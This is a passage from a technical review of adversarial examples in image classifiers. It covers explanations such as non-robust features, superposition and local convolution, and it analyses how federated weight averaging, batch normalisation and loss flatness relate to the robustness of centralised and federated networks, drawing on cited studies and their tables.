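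To test their idea, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then used that class as its label. A picture that still looked like a dog might therefore be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels. The new network had learned to classify the ordinary photographs, even though its training labels looked wrong to a person.

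*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of this dataset. In one, the wrong class was random, so only the perturbation could predict the label. In the other, the wrong class depended on the true one. For example, every dog might be labelled "cat". The visible shape of a dog then also predicted "cat", which would mislead the network on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also built a dataset that kept only the robust features. Ordinary training on it produced a network with some resistance to attack, while training on the non-robust data did not.

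The relabelling experiment is strong evidence that perturbations can carry real information about a class, since almost nothing else in the random version could have taught the network what a cat looks like. It does not show that all perturbations do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls perturbations "adversarial bugs" if they exploit a blind spot in one set of weights without adding or removing any useful pattern. Both kinds may exist. For example, when an attack on DenseNet-121 fails to push other networks' units towards the wrong class, a blind spot is a more natural explanation than a pattern that all networks learn.

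Researchers also disagree about what the fragile patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of a dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they should be called "features", on the grounds that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

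### Features that share directions

Another explanation is based on how a network stores features. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. The activations are then a sum of these directions, each weighted by the strength of its feature. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

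Suppose that 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. An ordinary image might contain three of them at full strength, which adds 0.3 to the target's reading, and the network can learn a negative bias that suppresses an error this small. An attacker who raises all 100 features by only 0.1 adds 1.0, as much as if the target feature were fully present. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same argument about pixels.

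Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism on an artificial task. Each input contained separate pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most total evidence. This rule let them check whether a perturbation had changed the correct answer or only the network's answer.

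When the hidden layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, attacks succeeded. The directions of the PGD perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. When the layer had one dimension for each class, the overlaps disappeared and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Making the layer wider also gives the network more capacity, so Stevinson and colleagues ran a second test with the width fixed and the number of classes varied. Robust accuracy fell as more classes shared the same dimensions.

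The same task suggests one reason attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them through attention. They placed a narrow layer just before the logits and measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's effects on classes other than the correct one and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when this layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

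If these overlaps were the main cause of vulnerability, widening the layer should have made the network more robust. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) notes that robustness instead stayed low and roughly constant. Crowding in earlier layers could still have contributed. A network can also use fewer dimensions than it has. In a version without the narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

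Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In their artificial networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension (correlation 0.99). They also used sparse autoencoders to examine a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by combining a few directions at a time from a large set. The number of directions in use gives an estimate of how many features are active.

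| Point in ResNet-18 | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| First residual stage | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Second residual stage | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Third residual stage | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Fourth residual stage | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

At the last stage, PGD raised the number of active features by a factor of 2.8, while FGSM raised it by only 2%. Gorton and Lewis interpret the PGD figure as a sign that iterative attacks exploit interference that accumulates through the layers. But FGSM also causes many errors in undefended networks, so errors do not seem to require a large increase in active features. The increase could also come from the autoencoder used to measure it, because an autoencoder fitted to ordinary activations may need many more directions to describe unusual ones, whether or not features interfere.

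*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, although it should reliably do so if interference were the main cause. Superposition was measured by counting features, with less weight given to rarely active ones. Adversarial training increased this count in wide networks with easy tasks and reduced it in narrow networks with hard ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the late layers gained up to four times as many.

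A network can therefore become more robust while representing more features. This is compatible with the superposition account, because the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarially trained artificial networks were often more robust than their feature counts predicted. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved whether superposition is necessary and how common the mechanism is in deep networks.

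### Local filters and high frequencies

Convolution could add a weakness of its own, because it applies the same small filter at every position. Tsuzuku and Sato's single-wave test gives some evidence for this, since it found weak spots in convolutional networks that were mostly absent from networks of dense layers. Yin and colleagues (2019) observed that perturbations against standard convolutional networks consist mainly of high frequencies.

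*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) attributes this bias to the size of the filters. A filter that covers only a few pixels cannot select a narrow band of frequencies. For example, the smoothing filter [¼, ½, ¼] only halves the amplitude of a wave that repeats every four pixels. An average over a whole row of 32 pixels removes every wave that completes a whole number of cycles across the row and keeps only the constant part.

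Ortega Caro and colleagues trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 to separate the effect of small filters from that of shared weights. The first used ordinary local convolution, the second used filters as wide as the image, the third used local filters with different weights at every position, and the fourth was fully connected. Only the first produced perturbations with energy strongly concentrated at high frequencies, so this concentration seems to need both small filters and shared weights. It did not appear on MNIST, whose images contain little useful high-frequency information.

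They then hid an artificial signal for each class in one frequency band of the training and test images. Linear networks reached only 35% to 41% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so a much higher score shows that a network had found the signal. These are the scores for networks with three hidden layers.

| Linear network | Low-frequency signal | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local convolution | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
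| Full-width convolution | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Local filters, weights not shared | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

This result connects convolution with the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues. All four networks found the low-frequency signal, but only local convolution made full use of the faint signals at medium and high frequencies. If real photographs contain similar signals, convolutional networks are more likely to learn them, and an attacker can then reverse them. In a related finding, the perturbations that succeeded against a ResNet-18 learning CIFAR-10 were larger and mostly low-frequency early in training, then became smaller and moved to higher frequencies as accuracy improved.

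Ortega Caro and colleagues also offer a proof that, in linear networks, smaller filters shift the overall response towards high frequencies. The proof is less convincing than the experiments because it shows only that smaller filters lower an upper limit on the low-frequency share of the response, and the share itself does not have to fall with the limit. For example, a stack of [¼, ½, ¼] filters removes more of the high frequencies with every layer, even though the filters are small. Small filters therefore allow a network to use high frequencies, but whether it does depends on the data and the training.

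An attacker can produce the perturbation with a convolution. *Almost for Free* (Warnecke and Rieck, 2026) shows that applying a single 3 × 3 image filter once to a photograph can create an adversarial example. The abstract reports success rates of 30% to 80%, and the introduction 45% to 94%, for three convolutional ImageNet networks (VGG-13, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3). Warnecke and Rieck also tested each filter on the networks it was not made for, at two perturbation strengths. At the stronger level, the filters reached 69% to 102% of the success rate of the target network's own filter. At the weaker level, the ResNet-50 filter reached only about half of that rate on the other two networks, while the other filters reached at least 75% of it.

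These perturbations were not very small. At the stronger level, the root-mean-square change was about 25 brightness levels, whereas the common ℓ∞ budget allows at most eight. Altering the edges in an image was not enough on its own, since an ordinary edge-detection filter did no better than random noise of equal strength against VGG-13 or ResNet-50.

The specially made filters may work by bringing out a high-frequency texture that the network recognises. At the weaker level, with a root-mean-square change of about eight brightness levels and a 5 × 5 filter, 39% of the successful attacks on ResNet-50 produced the label "window screen". A window screen is a fine, regular mesh. Warnecke and Rieck did not test networks without convolution, so their results cannot show whether convolution makes this attack possible.

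### How much convolution is to blame

Convolution seems to affect what a perturbation looks like more than whether one exists. Ortega Caro and colleagues attacked 18 CIFAR-10 models with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The models included fully connected, locally connected and convolutional networks, as well as vision transformers. The attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every model.

The perturbations for transformers had more energy at low frequencies than those for a ResNet-18 that Ortega Caro and colleagues had stopped training at a similar accuracy of about 80%. A standard vision transformer still contains one step that resembles convolution, because it processes every image patch with the same weights. Giving each patch its own weights moved the perturbations to even lower frequencies, but the attack still succeeded on at least 99.9% of images.

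Since every model failed almost completely, this test cannot rank them by robustness. An attack might need a budget of 1/255 to fool one architecture and 4/255 to fool another, and both would fail at 8/255. The models also differed in clean accuracy, from 35% for a linear network to 92% for the fully trained ResNet-18. The results show that removing convolution does not make a network safe at this budget, but convolution could still make the smallest successful perturbation somewhat smaller or larger.

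One direct comparison appears to show that convolutional networks are far more vulnerable than fully connected ones. *A study on the deviations in performance of FNNs and CNNs* (Durga Shree N, Steve Mathew D A and Chowdhary, 2022) used FGSM to attack both kinds of network, trained on MNIST. The table shows the accuracy of two of these networks.

| FGSM budget ε | Fully connected, one hidden layer of 256 units | Three convolutions |
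|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88.7% | 94.5% |
| 0.3 | 87.0% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 88.6% | 16.4% |
| 16 | 86.2% | 19.2% |

Durga Shree N and colleagues conclude that fully connected networks are robust, but their results suggest that the attack failed. With a budget of 1 or more, an effective attack could have erased the digit completely, yet the network was still right almost 90% of the time on images that looked like pure noise to people.

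Rounding is one possible cause. When a network's confidence in the correct class rounds to exactly 100%, the computed gradient is zero, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. The results also conflict with those of Goodfellow and colleagues, who used the same attack at ε = 0.25 and produced error rates of 89.4% and 99.9% in two models without convolution.

In a broader test, *Testing the limits* (Zarras, Kollarou and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent advantage for either convolutional or fully connected networks. The study attacked four convolutional networks and one fully connected network with FGSM, PGD, C&W and DeepFool, a method that searches for a short path to another class. It used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Vulnerability varied with the network and the attack, and simpler networks sometimes did better than more complex ones. The networks also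 differed in size and depth, so the test could not isolate the effect of convolution. A fairer comparison would match the networks' clean accuracy and measure the smallest perturbation that fools each one.

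## How averaging clients' weights changes the layers

No published study appears to have followed the same perturbation, layer by layer, through a centralised and a federated convolutional network with the same architecture and similar clean accuracy. Yoon and colleagues traced attacks through well-known networks but did not compare ways of training them. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) compares matched networks under attack, and *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) makes a similar comparison outside image recognition, but both measure only the final predictions. Any account of how averaging affects propagation therefore relies on inference from one inequality about single layers and from measurements that researchers made mostly to explain lost accuracy on clean images.

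### A bound for each layer

The server averages a layer's filters weight by weight, and so also averages the matrices that they form:

K̄ = Σₖ pₖKₖ

Here Kₖ is client k's matrix after local training and pₖ = nₖ/n is its share of the data. When an activation change Δ enters the averaged layer, the output changes by Σ pₖKₖΔ. A sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, so

‖K̄Δ‖ ≤ Σₖ pₖ‖KₖΔ‖ ≤ (Σₖ pₖσₖ) · ‖Δ‖

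where σₖ is the worst-case gain of client k's layer. The worst-case gain after averaging is therefore at most the weighted mean of the clients' worst-case gains. This holds for convolutional and dense layers, however much the clients' data differ and however far their weights have drifted.

Suppose two clients hold equal amounts of data. After local training, client A has the filter [−1, 2, −1], with a worst-case gain of 4, and client B has [¼, ½, ¼], with a worst-case gain of 1. The averaged filter is [−0.375, 1.25, −0.375], whose gain at frequency ω is 1.25 − 0.75cos ω.

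| Change to the row of pixels | Client A | Client B | Averaged filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wave repeating every four pixels | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Alternating | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The averaged filter's worst-case gain is 2, below the clients' mean of 2.5, because the clients are most sensitive to different changes. The gain reaches the mean only if some change is the worst case for every client and all of them respond to it in the same direction. Opposite responses can cancel completely. For example, the filters [−1, 2, −1] and [1, −2, 1] each have a worst-case gain of 4, but their average is zero.

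Averaging can still leave a client worse off. The averaged filter's worst-case gain is twice client B's, and it passes both the constant change that client A's filter removed and the alternating change that client B's filter removed. The inequality relates the averaged layer only to the clients' layers, so a centrally trained layer could have a higher or lower gain than either.

### Why a lower gain may not help

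If the clients' filters cancel completely when averaged, the layer blocks both the perturbation and all information about the image. Partial cancellation weakens the responses that separate the classes, which can reduce the margin.

An ℓ∞ perturbation needs a size of about m/‖g‖₁ to close a margin of m, where g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the input. For a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 100, that is 0.02. If averaging lowers the gradient norm to 80 and the margin to 1, the required size falls to 0.0125, so the network is easier to attack even though it is less sensitive to the pixels.

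The inequality also fails to extend from one layer to a stack. Suppose client A applies [−1, 2, −1] and then [¼, ½, ¼], while client B applies the same two filters in the opposite order, with no ReLU between them. Both stacks have a gain of sin² ω, which is zero for the alternating change. Averaging turns both layers into [−0.375, 1.25, −0.375], so the averaged stack has a gain of

(1.25 − 0.75cos ω)²

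The averaged stack makes the alternating perturbation four times as large, although neither client's stack passes it on and each layer obeys the inequality. A wave that repeats every four pixels, which both clients' stacks pass on unchanged, grows by only 56%. If the classifier relied on that wave, averaging would amplify the attacker's perturbation more than the signal the classifier uses.

Multiplying out the averaged stack shows where the extra gain comes from. With A₁ and A₂ for client A's layers and B₁ and B₂ for client B's, it is

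¼(A₂A₁ + B₂B₁ + A₂B₁ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms combine one client's first layer with the other's second layer, a pairing that neither client trained. Clients start each round from the same weights, so they are unlikely to drift this far apart in one round. But smaller differences also produce cross terms of this kind, which can amplify or weaken a perturbation.

ReLUs are another reason that averaging clients' weights does not generally give a network that averages their predictions. If one client has a unit that computes ReLU(x) and the other client's corresponding unit computes ReLU(−x), their outputs at x = 2 are 2 and 0, with a mean of 1. The averaged weight is zero, so the averaged unit outputs 0.

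### Client drift by depth

The effect of these mismatches depends on which layers differ between clients. In *No Fear of Heterogeneity*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured these differences by giving the same images to different clients' networks and comparing the activations in each layer. They divided CIFAR-10 among ten clients, using either an IID split or a skewed one (α = 0.1), and trained with FedAvg for 100 rounds, with ten local passes over the data per round.

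Their measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold two clients' activations, with one row per image and each column centred on zero. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where each norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if both layers arrange the images in the same way, apart from a rotation or a uniform change of scale, and 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common.

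On the skewed split, similarity was lower in every layer than on the IID split. It tended to fall with depth and was lowest at the final layer. Luo, Chen and colleagues suggest that the final layer is most affected because it is closest to the labels, whose mix differs between clients. Early in training, each client's final-layer weights were larger for the classes it had more images of. The network had only two convolutional layers, followed by five dense ones, so the experiment gives little information about drift within a deep stack of convolutions.

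To find out how much the final layer reduced the finished network's accuracy, researchers retrained only that layer on all the clients' data, keeping the other layers fixed.

| Split of CIFAR-10 | Accuracy after FedAvg | After retraining the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 68.6% | 72.5% |
| α = 0.1 | 58.6% | 64.7% |
| α = 0.05 | 52.3% | 57.5% |

At α = 0.1, retraining the final layer on a fiftieth of the data raised accuracy to 63.6%. The final layer therefore caused a substantial part of the loss of clean accuracy. The retrained networks still did not match those trained on IID data. The experiment did not include attacks.

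Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, studied deeper networks, including VGG-13 and residual networks with up to 50 layers. Each client had 500 training images in a single style, such as clip art or quick sketches. They compared each client's network just before averaging with the averaged network. In ResNet-50, the distance between the two networks' weights tended to fall with depth, except at the final layer, while the distance between their activations rose.

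These opposite trends are possible because differences accumulate. Let hₖ be the activations entering a layer in client k's network and h̄ those entering it in the averaged network. Ignoring the added constants, the layer's outputs differ by

K̄h̄ − Kₖhₖ = K̄(h̄ − hₖ) + (K̄ − Kₖ)hₖ

The first term is the difference from earlier layers, which the averaged layer stretches or shrinks as it would an adversarial perturbation. The second is a new difference caused by drift in this layer's own weights. A late layer can therefore produce very different activations even if averaging hardly changed its weights. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, this difference does not have a direction chosen to reduce the margin as much as possible.

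Averaging also spread out the activations of images from the same class, increasingly so in deeper layers. The effect was larger when clients trained for longer between averagings, with total training held constant, and when ResNet-34 had no skip connections. Zhu and colleagues suggest that skip connections help by carrying less disturbed activations forward from earlier layers. But skip connections can also carry an adversarial perturbation forward, so a design that makes averaging less disruptive may not make the network more robust. The averaged network's features were nevertheless more useful than a single client's for classifying other clients' images.

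Drift in one layer also affects its neighbours during training. *Federated Learning with Feedback Alignment* (2025) derives an upper limit on how far two clients' updates to the same layer can differ. The limit grows with differences in the clients' activations, the next layer's weights and the error signals sent back from the output. The error-signal term is multiplied by the size of the next layer's weights, so large weights can spread a disagreement about labels back to earlier layers. Because it is only an upper limit, it does not predict which layer will drift most.

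Some newer methods average only selected layers. In *FedCKA* (2026), which trains 3D perception systems for driving, each client uses CKA to measure how similar its newly trained layers are to those of the previous global model. The client uses the result to choose which layers to send to the server for averaging and which to keep local. Clients then have different networks, so the same perturbation may grow at one client and shrink at another.

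Clients' activations thus differ most in the late layers, which is also where Yun and colleagues most often found adversarial changes growing fastest in residual networks. This overlap does not show that drift causes faster growth. Uniform changes of scale do not affect CKA, so multiplying all of one client's activations by ten would leave the similarity unchanged but make the layer's gain ten times as large. A direct test would send the same clean and perturbed images through the clients' networks just before averaging and through the averaged network just after, and compare the gains.

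### Batch normalisation across clients

The gain of batch normalisation in each channel is the learned scale γ divided by the stored standard deviation σ. *Hybrid Batch Normalisation* (2025) explains that the usual method estimates the stored statistics from a moving average over training batches, which assumes the batches come from the same distribution. Clients with non-IID data violate this assumption, and the server needs a rule for whose statistics to use.

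Averaging the clients' variances does not give the variance of the pooled data. With μₖ and σₖ for client k's mean and standard deviation and μ for the overall mean, the pooled variance is

σ² = Σₖ pₖσₖ² + Σₖ pₖ(μₖ − μ)²

The second sum measures how far apart the clients' means are, and a plain average of the variances leaves it out. Suppose a channel has a standard deviation of 1 at two equally large clients, but a mean of 0 at client A and 4 at client B. Averaging the variances gives σ = 1, so with γ = 1 the layer's gain is 1. The pooled variance is 1 + 4 = 5, which gives a gain of only 0.45. With the same learned weights, the layer therefore passes on both perturbations and the clean signal in this channel 2.2 times as strongly when the variances are averaged as when they are pooled, so the effect on robustness depends on how much the classifier relies on the channel.

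The stored mean affects which units the next ReLU switches off, though not the layer's gain. Suppose the channel's values follow a bell curve at each client and the layer adds no learned shift. If both clients use the overall mean of 2, about 2% of client A's values are positive after normalisation, compared with 98% of client B's. A perturbation in this channel would then pass through the ReLU almost everywhere in client B's images and almost nowhere in client A's. If each client used its own mean instead, about half of its values would be positive.

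The averaging inequality does not cover this layer either, because σ is in the denominator. Suppose one client has γ = 21 and σ = 7, a gain of 3, and another has γ = 1 and σ = 1, a gain of 1. Averaging the scales and the variances gives γ = 11 and σ = 5. The resulting gain is 2.2, which is above the clients' mean gain of 2.

*Stratify* (2025) reports that mismatched statistics can make training unstable and reduce performance. It describes FedTAN, in which clients send the mean and variance of each batch to the server during the forward pass and receive the averages. The server also averages the corresponding gradients during the backward pass. *Stratify* itself combines sums from the clients to obtain the statistics of the full batch. Both methods require clients to communicate within a training step, not just at the end of a round.

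In FedBN, each client keeps its own normalisation layers, and the server averages the rest. The clients then share the same convolutions but scale the activations between them differently, so an attack that one client computes on its own network is a transfer attack against the others.

### Flat and sharp minima

Researchers have also compared federated networks by how sensitive their loss is to changes in the weights. As the weights move away from a minimum, the loss rises faster if the minimum is sharp than if it is flat. A common measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue λ of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. Moving the weights a small distance r from a minimum in the steepest direction raises the loss by about λr²/2.

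Caldarola, Caputo and Ciccone (2022), in *Improving Generalization in Federated Learning by Seeking Flat Minima*, divided CIFAR-100 among 100 clients. In the most skewed setting, each client had images of only one class. After local training, λ was at most 14 for each client's network on its own data, but about 94 for the averaged network. A step of length 0.1 would therefore raise the loss by about 0.47 for the averaged network and by at most 0.07 for a client's. Part of this difference arises because a single class is very easy to learn.

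This result does not contradict an inequality in Yashwanth, Nayak and colleagues (2025), *Minimizing Layerwise Activation Norm Improves Generalization in Federated Learning*, which states that λ for the average of the clients' losses is at most the average of their separate λ values. The inequality applies only when every client's curvature is measured at the same weights, but Caldarola and colleagues measured each client's curvature at that client's own weights. The clients' losses may curve much more sharply at the averaged weights.

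*Consistency of Local and Global Flatness for Federated Learning* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method designed to find flat minima. Clients that used SAM reached flat minima, but when their data was strongly skewed, the averaged network did not. The paper relates this to a "flatness distance", the average squared distance of the clients' weights from their mean. Despite its name, this quantity measures client drift and does not include curvature. It can be large even when the averaged network is in a flat region, for example if two clients are far apart in the same wide, flat valley.

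Caldarola and colleagues obtained flatter averaged networks with SAM, with its adaptive version, ASAM, and by also averaging the server's weights over several rounds (stochastic weight averaging, or SWA). These are their results for the most skewed split.

| Training method | Largest eigenvalue | Clean accuracy with five clients per round |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93.5 | 30.3% |
| FedAvg with SAM | 70.3 | 31.0% |
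| FedAvg with ASAM | 30.1 | 36.0% |
| FedAvg with ASAM and SWA | 24.6 | 42.0% |

The eigenvalue comparison covers only federated networks, so it does not show that federated training leads to sharper minima than centralised training. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) studied decentralised training on perturbed images and found that it reached flatter solutions than centralised training when the perturbations were fairly small.

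### What flat weights imply about inputs

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, start from a linear model, in which a change to the input has the same effect as a change to the weights. For a dense layer W and an image x, one can write

W(x + δ) = (W + V)x, with V = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖²

If the loss on that image barely changes under any weight change as large as V, the perturbation δ does little harm. The argument is weaker for a convolutional layer because its weights are shared. A 3 × 3 filter over three colour channels has 27 weights but produces 1,024 outputs on a 32 × 32 grid, so changing the filter usually cannot reproduce the effect of an arbitrary δ.

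For a deep network, Walter and colleagues apply the idea to the final layer, where flat weights imply that the loss changes slowly around an image's activations. Extending this guarantee to pixels requires a bound on how much the earlier layers together can amplify a perturbation. If the loss is stable for activation changes up to a length of 1 and the earlier layers amplify perturbations by a factor of at most 50, the guarantee covers pixel perturbations up to a length of 0.02. Two networks with equally flat final layers can therefore differ greatly in robustness.

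Flatness also depends on the network's confidence. Walter and colleagues' measure of flatness contains the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is the probability that the network assigns to each class. With two classes, this sum is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.02 when it is 99% confident, whether or not it is right. Walter and colleagues found that attacks often move images into large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

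In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) found an error in a robustness guarantee based on curvature. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of individual examples cancel, but they need not be zero. Opazo's counterexample has three identical inputs, two with one label and one with the other. The best classifier gives the majority label a probability of 2/3, and examples with different labels still have opposing gradients. Changing the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss for the majority label by 0.00232, more than 210 times the curvature formula's limit. In federated training, the gradients of different clients can cancel in the same way.

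The omitted gradient term matters in trained networks too. Opazo perturbed the last hidden layer's activations in five CIFAR-10 residual networks, using 2,048 test images. In every case, changes of up to 0.3% of the activations' length raised the loss by more than the curvature term alone allowed. Opazo derives a corrected guarantee that includes the gradient, but applying it to pixels still requires a bound on the gain of the earlier layers.

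Curvature can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. In a ReLU network without biases, dividing one layer's weights by 10 and multiplying the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. However, the curvature with respect to the first layer's weights rises a hundredfold, and that with respect to the second layer's falls to a hundredth. This limits what can be concluded from the method of Yashwanth and colleagues, which seeks flatter minima by penalising large activations. They prove that the size of the activations entering a layer bounds the curvature with respect to its weights, but smaller activations alone do not make a network less sensitive to its input.

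Measures of flatness usually average over many images, and *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that this average can hide large increases in loss for individual inputs. Flatness also doesn't reliably rank trained networks by robustness. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), the network with the flattest loss around its weights had the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but not the highest robust accuracy on test images.

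## Centralised and federated models under attack

Researchers attack the trained networks and compare the results, because neither the gains of individual layers nor the flatness of the loss is enough to determine which training method gives the more robust network. They use white-box attacks and transfer attacks. Transfer attacks matter especially in federated learning, because any client may hold the model or a similar one.

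### White-box attacks

Yijiang Li, Ying Gao and Haohan Wang make the most direct comparison in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*. They split CIFAR-10 evenly and at random among 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round, and compared the resulting network with one trained on the pooled data. They tested ResNet-50 and a small convolutional network this way, then repeated the ResNet-50 comparison on ImageNet200, a set of photographs in 200 classes. They attacked the networks with ten-step PGD, under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet200.

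Li, Gao and Wang measured every network when its clean accuracy reached a set level and again at the end of training. The table gives robust accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Network | Centralised, full training | Federated, full training | Centralised, stopped early | Federated, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.40% (95%) | 0.02% (92%) | 0.01% (90%) | 0.05% (90%) |
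| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, adversarial training | 46.09% (89%) | 39.11% (81%) | 23.27% (81%) | 36.44% (80%) |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.35% (82%) | 3.98% (77%) | 1.24% (75%) | 3.68% (75%) |
| CIFAR-10, small network, adversarial training | 28.92% (77%) | 24.35% (73%) | 20.89% (73%) | 25.50% (73%) |
| ImageNet200, ResNet-50 | 8.41% (66%) | 15.68% (61%) | 3.68% (55%) | 13.42% (55%) |
| ImageNet200, ResNet-50, adversarial training | 32.84% (56%) | 41.13% (55%) | 31.20% (50%) | 38.31% (50%) |

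At equal clean accuracy, the federated network did better in all six comparisons, and Li, Gao and Wang conclude that federated models are more robust. After full training, the federated network did better in three comparisons and worse in three. The attack in the first row was too strong to rank the networks, since 0.40% and 0.02% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are only 40 images and two images.

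Comparing the networks at equal clean accuracy is reasonable, but early stopping may leave them at different stages of training. The centralised ResNet-50 with adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 23.27% at the early stopping point and 46.09% at the end of training. Its federated counterpart gained less than three percentage points over the same interval because it was already close to its final state. At the end of training, the centralised network had higher clean and robust accuracy than the federated one.

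ImageNet200 provides better evidence for the claim, because the federated network was ahead under both stopping rules. It scored 13.42% against 3.68% for the centralised network at equal accuracy, and 15.68% against 8.41% after full training, so early stopping cannot fully explain its lead.

The small network also received less training in its federated version than in its centralised one. In each round, ten clients trained on 500 images each. With one pass per round for 600 rounds, this was equivalent to 60 passes through CIFAR-10, against 200 for the centralised version. The federated ResNet-50 made five passes per round for 400 rounds, equivalent to 200 passes through the dataset, the same as its centralised version. Since the centralised small network lost robust accuracy as training went on (from 1.24% to 0.35%), the shorter federated training may explain part of the gap.

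The optimisers were different too. The federated clients used a learning rate of 0.1 without momentum, and the centralised networks used a rate of 0.01 with a momentum of 0.9. With this momentum, each step includes 90% of the previous one, so steps in a steady direction grow to as much as ten times their original size. A rate of 0.01 then acts much like a rate of 0.1, so the effective difference between the learning rates was probably less than tenfold.

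Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, measured how much the learning rate can affect robustness to attack. They trained a centralised ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.4. They ran a transfer attack and the Square attack, with Square limited to 500 queries to the network per image, and counted the images whose predicted label stayed the same.

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Label unchanged by transfer attack | Label unchanged by Square |
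|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |

The learning rate alone can therefore produce larger differences than most of those between the centralised and federated networks, and the direction depends on the attack. But between 0.01 and 0.1, the two rates that Li, Gao and Wang used, the results changed by only one point and four points. The optimiser is a plausible cause, but these figures don't establish the size of its effect because neither attack was white-box. A cleaner comparison would train both networks with the same optimiser and report robust accuracy at many points during training.

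*On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* compares centralised and decentralised adversarial training, the latter of which has no central server. At small perturbation budgets, such as 3/255 under the ℓ∞ norm, the decentralised networks were more accurate on both clean and perturbed images, which is consistent with the ImageNet200 figures.

### A contrary claim from energy data

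*Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* concludes the opposite, that attacks affect federated models more than centralised ones. It uses an LSTM, which reads a sequence one step at a time, and a transformer to detect irregular days in the hourly electricity use of 19 households. Neither model has convolutional layers, so the study applies only indirectly to image classifiers.

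Its own figures also support the conclusion only in part. These are the attack success rates against models trained on clean data.

| Attack | LSTM, centralised | LSTM, federated | Transformer, centralised | Transformer, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10.1% | 14.2% | 12.5% | 17.2% |
| FGSM | 49.4% | 53.0% | 61.2% | 71.1% |
| PGD | 86.8% | 78.6% | 82.0% | 76.2% |

FGSM succeeded more often against the federated models than against the centralised ones, but PGD, the stronger attack, succeeded less often. The paper's text nevertheless describes both attacks as more successful against the federated models. The federated models were less accurate on clean data (91.6% compared with 95.7% for the LSTM, and 86.7% compared with 96.2% for the transformer). Random noise also changed more of their predictions, which suggests that more of their inputs had small margins.

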